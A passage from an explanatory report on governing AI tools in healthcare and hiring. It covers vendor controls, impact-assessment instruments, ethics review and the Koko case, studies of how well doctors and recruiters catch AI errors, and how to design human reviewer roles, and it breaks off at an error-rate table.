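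CHAI is trying to let vendors answer a set of questions once and have many hospitals accept the answers. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes 57 draft controls, drawn from more than 800 questions in hospital questionnaires. Sixteen apply to every vendor, and the rest depend on the risk level. CHAI has not yet piloted the controls to find out whether the evidence is sufficient.

Some of the documents are easy to overrate, such as the SOC 2 report in CHAI's evidence packages. For this report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls over matters such as security. Even a spotless report doesn't show that a tool that ranks job applicants is good at finding accountants.

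Before a high-risk tool affects anyone, the organisation should also test it on its own cases. CHAI's lifecycle includes a "silent" evaluation and then a small pilot. In the silent evaluation, the system runs on live cases but staff don't act on its outputs. A hospital can compare these outputs with its doctors' diagnoses. An employer can run an applicant-ranking tool on last year's vacancies, but this is a weaker test because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. It would at least show whether the tool gives low rankings to people the company hired and was happy with.

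The committee can then approve the use, approve it with conditions or refuse it. It should review the use again if the model, the task or the people affected change. For example, a coaching chatbot approved as a practice tool needs a new review before anyone uses its transcripts to judge performance.

### Choosing an impact assessment

An impact assessment is written before launch and describes whom a system could harm, how, and what will prevent that harm. Several standard forms exist, and they differ most in who must complete them and whether anyone outside the organisation sees the completed assessment.

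| Instrument | Who must use it | What it covers | Who outside sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | Necessity, risks to people and safeguards | The regulator, if it asks or if high risk remains |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Certain deployers only | Effects on all fundamental rights, oversight and complaints | The market surveillance authority |
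| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody; voluntary | How the organisation manages AI as a whole | An auditor, if it wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody; voluntary | How to assess one system's effects on people and society | Nobody |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | A questionnaire that sets an impact level from I to IV | The public |

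For a private employer in the EU, the data protection assessment is the main obligation. It is required, for example, when a company systematically profiles people and bases significant decisions on the result, as with most CV rankers. The employer must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives where appropriate. The law firm Freshfields notes that this assessment focuses on risks from personal data, while the AI Act's assessment also covers rights such as freedom of expression and access to justice.

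Far fewer organisations owe the AI Act's assessment than its name suggests. Article 27, headed *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers two groups:

- public bodies, and private entities that provide public services, when they deploy a system for one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure
- any deployer, public or private, that uses a high-risk system to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

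An ordinary private company that ranks applicants doesn't have to do an assessment under this article, even though its ranker is high-risk. A private hospital probably does, since *Recital 96* in the Act's preamble gives healthcare as an example of a public service. But the requirement applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment and emergency triage but not most diagnostic software. That software is high-risk under a different part of the Act because it is a medical device. The hospital would therefore have to assess a tool that ranks nurses' job applications, but not one that looks for bleeding in patients' heads.

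Where the duty applies, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must do this before first use and keep the document up to date. For the uses in Annex III, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. The deployer can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it, so a company that only has to do that assessment can add the missing questions with little extra work.

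ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation runs its AI. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but the certificate does not establish that any particular tool is safe. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing a single AI system, which makes it more useful to a committee reviewing a proposal, but no one certifies organisations against it.

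Any organisation can use Canada's questionnaire for free. Unlike the other instruments, it ties the answers to set consequences. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results, so journalists and researchers can spot careless answers.

### What employers can copy from hospitals

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is the most developed model in health care. It has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. Eight playbooks followed in May 2026, with worksheets and examples that more than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop, according to CHAI (2026).

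The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification in June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it covers how an organisation governs, monitors and explains its AI, but does not validate individual products. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that radiology is getting its own scheme, with ten pilot sites in 2027. These programmes are too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients.

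Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen criticize the guidance in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may lack the expertise for an independent bias audit. They also doubt that thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. States license doctors, so hospitals don't have to examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to evaluate AI instead, which the Trump administration opposed. One worry is that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors.

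Employers can copy most of the model, including the registry, the designated lead, the reports to the board, the vendor questions and the training for each role. The rule of monitoring tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients can also apply to decisions about applicants and staff. An employer would then frequently check a tool that ranks applicants and occasionally check one that formats job adverts.

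Safety reporting is harder for employers to copy. A hospital can send a de-identified account of an AI error to an independent patient safety organisation, which can spot the same fault elsewhere. Employers generally have no such body, so a company that discovers its ranking tool marks down applicants with career breaks has no routine way to warn the vendor's other customers. A contract can partly make up for this by requiring the vendor to tell every customer about serious faults. Employers in the same industry could also share their test results, which would reduce the duplicated work that Palmieri and colleagues describe.

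### When a rollout is also research

Some rollouts need review by a research ethics board as well as by the organisation itself. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that checks whether its new chatbot shortens its own phone queues is usually improving its service. If it randomly assigns patients to a human or a chatbot to learn which gives better support, and plans to publish the answer, it is doing research on them. Publication alone doesn't make a project research, since hospitals also publish accounts of ordinary improvements.

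Koko, a non-profit that runs an online service where users reply to each other's problems, is an example of how blurred this boundary can be. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an early large language model, to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies that peer supporters could edit or send. Morris reported that people rated these messages higher than purely human ones and that response times fell by half. But he wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

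Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris answered that the supporters had chosen to use the drafts, that the replies carried a note about the bot, and that Koko had been testing a product feature, which a university ethics board would have exempted. His critics thought a board should have decided whether it was exempt.

The critics have the better argument on ethics. Koko gave vulnerable people something untested, compared their ratings and drew a public conclusion about simulated empathy in general, which looks a lot like research. But the federal rules mostly cover research that the government conducts or funds, and institutions that choose to follow them, so a privately funded service can legally run such a trial without asking any board. Koko had a human in the loop for every message, who protected recipients from bad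 wording but could not consent on their behalf.

An organisation should ask for outside advice if it plans to assign people at random, withhold usual support, try something unproven on vulnerable people or publish general conclusions. The project's leader shouldn't decide that it is exempt from ethics review. A review board can often confirm an exemption in writing, and a company without its own board can pay an independent one. Other countries have different rules. In the UK, for example, research that recruits NHS patients generally needs approval from a research ethics committee even if a company pays for it.

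Approval from such a board doesn't replace the organisation's own review. Under US rules, boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as what happens to a profession or a patient group if everyone adopts the tool.

### Whether reviews change decisions

Stanford University created a separate panel to cover those wider effects, and its results are some of the little direct evidence on the subject. Researchers could not receive certain AI grants until they had described their project's risks to society and discussed them with the panel. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reported that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year and that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced their project's design. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers were judging their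 own behaviour and a grant proposal is easier to change than a product already promised to customers.

Evidence from deployers is more limited. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study in which 61% of US hospitals that used AI or other predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures don't show how many hospitals rejected or changed a tool as a result. Nobody seems to have compared the harm at similar organisations with and without a review.

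*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with 38 providers, deployers and experts in five countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical matters and business risk, and nobody who worked on employment tools mentioned the right to engage in work. They usually relied on human oversight as a remedy, with little evidence that it was effective. The interviews took place before the AI Act's assessments were due, so practice may improve, but the agency concluded that self-assessment works only with independent oversight.

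A review can become mere paperwork if the sponsor fills in the form after the contract is signed, when an honest answer would be expensive, or if the template rewards promises. In Canada's questionnaire, a department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets 15% off its impact score. This deduction moves a system that scores 55% from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where that isn't required. The safeguards may be real, but the department's own answers have helped remove the requirement for a human decision.

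An organisation can check its ethics reviews by recording the date of each one, what the committee changed and how often it refused a proposal. A committee that has approved 60 proposals without changing any is probably not reviewing them closely. The board should then pick a few approved systems and ask their owners to demonstrate the safeguards described on the form.

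## How well people catch AI errors

Organisations that deploy AI usually respond to concerns about it by promising that a person will check its output. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong.

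In medical studies, doctors with AI advice usually do better than doctors without it, but they miss many of the AI's mistakes and tend to score lower than the AI alone. In hiring studies, members of the public copied an AI's racial bias almost exactly, while recruiters at a real job portal corrected part of a gender imbalance.

### Screening CVs with a biased AI

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people in the United States through an online survey platform and asked them to shortlist job candidates. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four CVs were equally strong. Two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled race. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Participants who avoided the decoy had to favour one group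 by picking two of its candidates and only one from the other.

Participants did one round without AI and then three with recommendations that the researchers had scripted. One set of recommendations was balanced. Another was moderately biased, at rates taken from tests of real language models, and another was severely biased, recommending only candidates of one race. Some participants saw bias that matched common stereotypes and others saw the reverse. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

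| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the severe bias slightly but did not resist the moderate bias. For low-paid jobs, they followed the severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time.

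The four candidates in this experiment were equally good, so no single recommendation was wrong. The moderate bias existed only in the pattern across many shortlists. Even a careful recruiter has almost no way to see such a pattern when approving one shortlist at a time, but someone who reviews the totals every month can see it.

Scepticism didn't protect participants much either. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended no white candidates for them. Those who said the recommendations hadn't mattered to them shifted their choices by an average of only 4% when severe bias followed the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. Perhaps they watched only for the kind of bias they had heard of. These comparisons were exploratory, as was the finding that hiring experience made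 no difference.

The University of Washington summary also reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to detect unconscious bias. However, the paper describes this only as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this evidence doesn't justify an employer buying such tests.

The participants were not recruiters, ChatGPT had written the work histories, and nobody's job depended on the result. Professionals with more at stake might do better. But Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified decoy, whom the AI never recommended, so the results describe the people who were paying attention.

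### Recruiters at a real job portal

Kaya and Bogers studied how professional recruiters used the CV ranker at Jobindex, with data on 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each month, they divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a common American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as unacceptable.

| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio of women to men |
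|---|---|
| The ranker's top picks, if nobody had intervened | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the ranker's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, then searched for more | 0.85 |
| ...their contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| ...their contacts from the later search | 0.88 |

The most solid comparison here is within the jobs where recruiters used the list. For those jobs, the ranker's top picks had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters' choices from the list closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity, and their own searches afterwards closed more of it.

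The claim that recruiters and AI together are fairer than recruiters alone is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how hard it looked, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The paper also reports a difference of 0.063, but its averages (0.854 and 0.813) differ by 0.041.

It is unclear how the recruiters corrected the imbalance, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for variety, consciously or not. They also suspect that the ranker learned its imbalance from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, hiding these details may explain the correction at least as much as the recruiters' vigilance does.

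A more balanced list is also not necessarily a more accurate one, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. But candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively, which suggests that the recruiters weren't choosing worse matches to achieve balance.

Besides their training, two advantages help explain why these recruiters did better than Wilson's participants. They could look beyond the list, while the participants could only choose among five CVs. Jobindex recruiters also had time to think, at least in quieter months, and the ratio rose with each more deliberate step, from 0.73 for the CVs they viewed to 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for the people they contacted.

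### How doctors respond to right and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers often know which answer is correct, so they can count errors directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Their system, CORA, uses a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used.

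Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

An average like this can hide dangerous behaviour, because the AI may fix many small errors while talking doctors out of correct diagnoses. The study therefore reports two measures of reliance:

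- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. It was 64.3% (110 of 171).
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer. It was 64.6% (31 of 48).

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both measures. A physician who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The measures leave out cases where the physician and the AI were both right or both wrong, because choosing between their answers wouldn't affect whether she ended up right.

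These physicians did not defer to CORA blindly, but when it wrongly contradicted a correct answer, they gave that answer up about one time in three. The estimate is rough because it is based on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for keeping the correct answer runs from 51% to 78%.

The study's counts also show how well the physicians guarded against CORA's mistakes. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or about a third. They also ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right, mostly because they had kept their own answer.

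| Who answered | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |

On these questions, CORA helped the physicians a lot, but the physicians' review made CORA's answers worse. This doesn't show that a hospital can do without physicians. The questions came from public exam collections, which the model may have seen in training, and they listed possible answers, which patients don't provide. CORA, using the same family of model, got only 62% right on open-ended questions based on newer case reports. Scores in the two formats aren't strictly comparable, but physicians could plausibly add more on the open-ended questions.

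### Why citations helped and hurt

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept her right answer when CORA was wrong | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Supporting citations made physicians more willing to accept CORA's answer, whether or not it was right. Relying on citations is usually sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 66% when they did not.

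The habit of judging a citation by its relevance fails when the passage covers, for example, the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that makes one answer correct. A physician who sees the match can feel that she has checked the answer when she has only confirmed that the passage is on topic. She is worse off than with no citation, because she would have been suspicious of an answer without one. The participants also had few other ways to check the answers, since the researchers had asked them not to consult colleagues or textbooks.

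This explanation is plausible but unproven. Chanda and colleagues used the physicians' own ratings of the citations, made after CORA had shown its answer, instead of assigning good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted herself may have rated the passages generously, so the doubt could explain both the rating and the switch. The study also had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the overall improvement may come from reconsidering.

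Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a randomised 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians judged written cases with AI advice. Systematically biased advice lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

A reviewer can also fail by ignoring the AI when it is right. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) report a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians. They based the cases on real electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous.

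Each physician wrote a plan for each of six patients. For two patients, they could use ordinary references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use any resources they chose. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful. Software compared the 606 plans with those ratings, and errors that could cause severe harm counted most.

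Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below leading models working alone. Many hardly used the chat window. Some never wrote to it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

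The last result is encouraging because it means the doctors and the AI made different mistakes. But it is a calculation, and no doctor in the study worked that way. It also provides little evidence about whether doctors would have caught harmful suggestions.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The software was strict about steps that a plan implied but did not state, and many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not write down. The comparison between physicians who used the AI and those who didn't is even weaker evidence, because the physicians chose whether to use it.

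When the study tested AI systems without doctors, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. Omissions are hard to catch by reading, because a careful reviewer can spot a wrong dose on the page but will notice a missing blood test only if she has thought of it herself.

### What earlier studies had found

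*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people outperformed the AI on their own, according to MIT Sloan, and the combinations also did well at creating content. When people were worse than the AI, giving them the final decision lowered the results. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of fake reviews, which an AI alone spotted with 73% accuracy. Adding people lowered that accuracy.

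The review's search for experiments ended in June 2023, according to its abstract on The Living Library, so it mostly predates today's language models. The pattern it found has still held up. In Chanda's study, CORA did better than the physicians, and the two together did better than the physicians alone but worse than CORA alone.

Trials with GPT-4 had similar results. Bokov and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a follow-up on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctors with AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

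Better AI can make reviewers perform worse. In his 2022 doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality and found that some were "falling asleep at the wheel". According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. This looks like automation bias. Recruiters who no longer expect mistakes may stop reading the CVs, which would make them more likely to miss a rare error than they were to miss a common one.

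### Simulated cases and real work

Most of this evidence comes from simulations:

| Study | Setting | Reviewers | What counted as an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Invented CVs | Members of the public | Favouring one race among equal candidates |
| Chanda and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Physicians in dermatology | A wrong answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Written cases based on real consultations | Generalist physicians | A harmful or missing step |
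| Kaya and Bogers | Real recruiting, not randomised | Professional recruiters | Too few women |

A simulation may understate how well reviewers catch AI errors, because carelessness harms no one and reviewers can't question the patient or call a job applicant's references. It may also overstate how well they do by imposing checks that few clinics would demand. In Chanda's study, physicians had to answer before seeing the AI's output and then rate every citation.

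Simulations are also short. Wilson's participants saw three sets of recommendations and Chanda's physicians answered 16 questions, while a recruiter may use the same ranker every day for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

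Over time, reviewers might catch fewer errors because they grow complacent or tired of alerts, or more because they learn where the tool goes wrong. At Jobindex, the balance between women and men improved over 27 months on jobs where recruiters used the ranker's list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning its strengths and weaknesses. But the ranker's top picks also became more balanced, although nobody had retrained it, so some of the improvement probably came from changes in the pool of CVs.

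### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), then at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. He found that few cited any evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

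He argues first that people can't reliably do what these rules require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures. Explaining the algorithm's advice doesn't fix this and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

A safeguard that doesn't work is worse than openly having none. Once a law promises human oversight, an agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to justify. If the algorithm then harms someone, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output, not on the managers who bought the system.

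Green's example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is only allowed to confirm what the judge would have done anyway. To improve sentences, the score must influence them, and then the concerns about its accuracy still apply.

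Much of his evidence comes from real workplaces. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In private hiring, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter stays in the job.

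Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing before adopting one, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public review and approval. His criticism applies to people who judge single outputs, not to those who set a system's limits or review its aggregate results.

### The reply, and how both sides fare

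The usual reply to evidence of bad review is that review should be designed better. Kaya and Bogers conclude from the Jobindex data that human oversight can correct algorithmic bias, though not remove it. Even Wilson and colleagues, whose participants did badly, want to keep people in hiring decisions because they are flexible and accountable. They would improve the AI and training. Green himself mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

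The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. People and machines make different errors, which tend to cancel out when their opinions are pooled. This requires separate opinions, and a doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own no longer contributes one. The finding therefore supports asking both and comparing their answers, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary sign-off, where a doctor reviews and approves the AI's diagnosis.

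The evidence on whether reviewers catch the AI's errors mostly supports Green. Wilson's participants did not correct for moderate bias in the AI. Chanda's physicians corrected about a third of CORA's wrong answers, but for each one they corrected, they ended up wrong on about two that CORA had got right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, which shows how much the AI helped the physicians. The value of their review is how much it improved on the AI alone, and in this study it made the results worse.

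Still, people can sometimes oversee AI well, so Green overstates the case if he means that they can't do it at all. The same physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when no citation seemed to back CORA's wrong one, and Jobindex's recruiters improved on the ranker in daily work. Reviewers seem to do well when they have information that the AI lacks, or when the error is visible in the case before them. For example, a hiring manager who has interviewed a candidate has information that the software lacks, but a clerk who rereads the CV it has just scored usually doesn't.

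No experiment here tests the claim that oversight rules make flawed systems seem legitimate. That claim is about courts, legislators and managers, so it needs a different kind of evidence. *Loomis* is consistent with it, as is the EU agency's finding that deployers relied on human oversight with little sign that it was effective. Newer laws address the problem only partly. For example, Colorado's law calls for evidence that a manager actually reviewed the candidates, but a manager can document a review thoroughly without having caught any errors.

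Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable even if he is too pessimistic. An ethics committee can apply it by asking how many of the AI's errors reviewers corrected in a pilot, and how many of its correct outputs they changed for the worse. If they made more outputs worse than they corrected, the organisation may still want a person in the decision for other reasons, such as giving an applicant a hearing, but it can't count that person as protection against error.

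## Setting up the reviewer's job

Reviewers do better when they have information the AI lacks and time to use it. Both depend mostly on the organisation, which decides who reviews, what they see on screen, how many cases they get and what happens to them when they disagree with the AI. It can also estimate before the system goes live whether their review will lower the error rate.

### A framework and its hiring example

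Gaube and colleagues start by separating the task from its oversight. The task layer holds the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer holds the people who watch that work, and it usually needs at least three kinds of overseer:

- real-time overseers, who correct or stop single outputs before they do harm
- systemic overseers, who watch results across many cases and can change or retrain the system
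- compliance overseers, who enforce legal and contractual duties.

Each of them repeats the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. To monitor well, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a remedy that is practical in the time left.

In the paper's hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The known weakness is that poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

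| Overseer | What she watches | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Technician (systemic) | Benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the system |
| Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Warn the others, stop the system or propose a fix |

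The best feature of this design is a tool that warns the manager when the audio or the transcript is poor. She can't tell from a score of 41% that the software misheard the applicant, but a warning gives her a reason to watch the video.

The example also has gaps that a real employer would have to fill. Both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system, so each may wait for the other. Gaube and colleagues noticed a similar risk when they filled in their template for the hiring case, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definition. The example also leaves interventions to the overseers' discretion and sets no numerical threshold at which someone must act. The manager is also responsible for completing the task quickly, which gives her a reason not to watch videos. An employer should add the name of the person who must stop the system, the result that requires that person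 to stop it, and the number of minutes the manager has for each applicant. The template is a good way to find such gaps, but Gaube and colleagues applied it only on paper, so nobody knows yet whether it reduces harm.

### Competence and authority to disagree

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers preparing for the AI Act, including whether the developer, the recruiter or someone else is responsible for oversight. For decisions about individual applicants, the recruiter is usually the better choice because she knows the job and didn't build the software she is checking.

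The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text that preceded the authority's final guidelines, contains a good test of a reviewer's competence: whether she could make the decision without the algorithm. She also needs to know roughly how the system reaches its results and how often it is wrong. Where one person can't master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests a "team in the loop", such as a doctor working with a colleague who understands the model.

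A reviewer's skills can fade if the AI does most of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, recommends scheduled practice without the AI. A recruiter could occasionally screen the applicants for a vacancy by hand, which would also show her employer whether she can still do it.

An organisation can easily give reviewers formal authority to correct an algorithm, and can just as easily undermine it. When Poland's public employment offices introduced an algorithm that profiled unemployed people, the staff handbook said that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the Dutch authority, staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. The authority also describes a manager who sees that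 a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has not been shown how to correct it.

An organisation still needs to record overrides so that it can learn from them. It can make reviewers less reluctant to override by asking for the same short reason whether they accept the output or depart from it, so that disagreeing takes no extra work. The Dutch authority would not punish reviewers for honest mistakes, though it expects organisations to check the quality of the reviewers' work.

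### What the reviewer sees, and when

Roy and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the source evidence and a defined checking task, as well as authority. The form of the AI's output affects how easily she can check it. A rubric that lists each requirement separately gives her claims she can compare with the CV, such as "no payroll experience", while a recommendation to reject gives her only a conclusion.

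Pointing reviewers to the evidence can also save time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking court files from cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. With AI findings and citations to the file, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 24% to 34% faster, although the time saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements. Citations had a more mixed effect on Chanda's physicians, who tended to accept wrong answers that seemed supported. One likely reason is that reviewers can use a citation to confirm that a document is in a file, but not that a diagnosis is right.

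The reviewer should also have information that the AI lacked. The Dutch authority gives the example of a dentist appointment that explains why a worker clocked in late. How the AI's output is presented matters too. Showing a fraud score in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a risk score of 0.5 means little unless she knows how other people score.

Seeing the AI's answer first can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 312 people and showed them a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On a scale where 0 means the estimate stayed at that number and 1 means it reached the true value, people averaged 0.51 when they saw the number first and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards. This supports asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see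 the AI's answer.

The protection is only partial. Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them. In Everett's trial, AI helped doctors whichever order they used. The record is a more certain benefit, because the organisation can use it to compare the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's output and her final decision. Researchers use the same comparison to measure anchoring, as in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment run with and without time pressure.

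Judging first also removes most of the time saved, since the reviewer does the whole job on every case. A compromise is to require it only for a random fifth of cases and for any that seem especially serious.

### When review lowers the error rate

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors:

- *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
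- *f* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the reviewer catches 65% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. These figures are illustrative, and an organisation should replace them with results from its own pilot.

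| Per 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 40 |
| Errors she misses | 35 | 14 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 45 | 48 |
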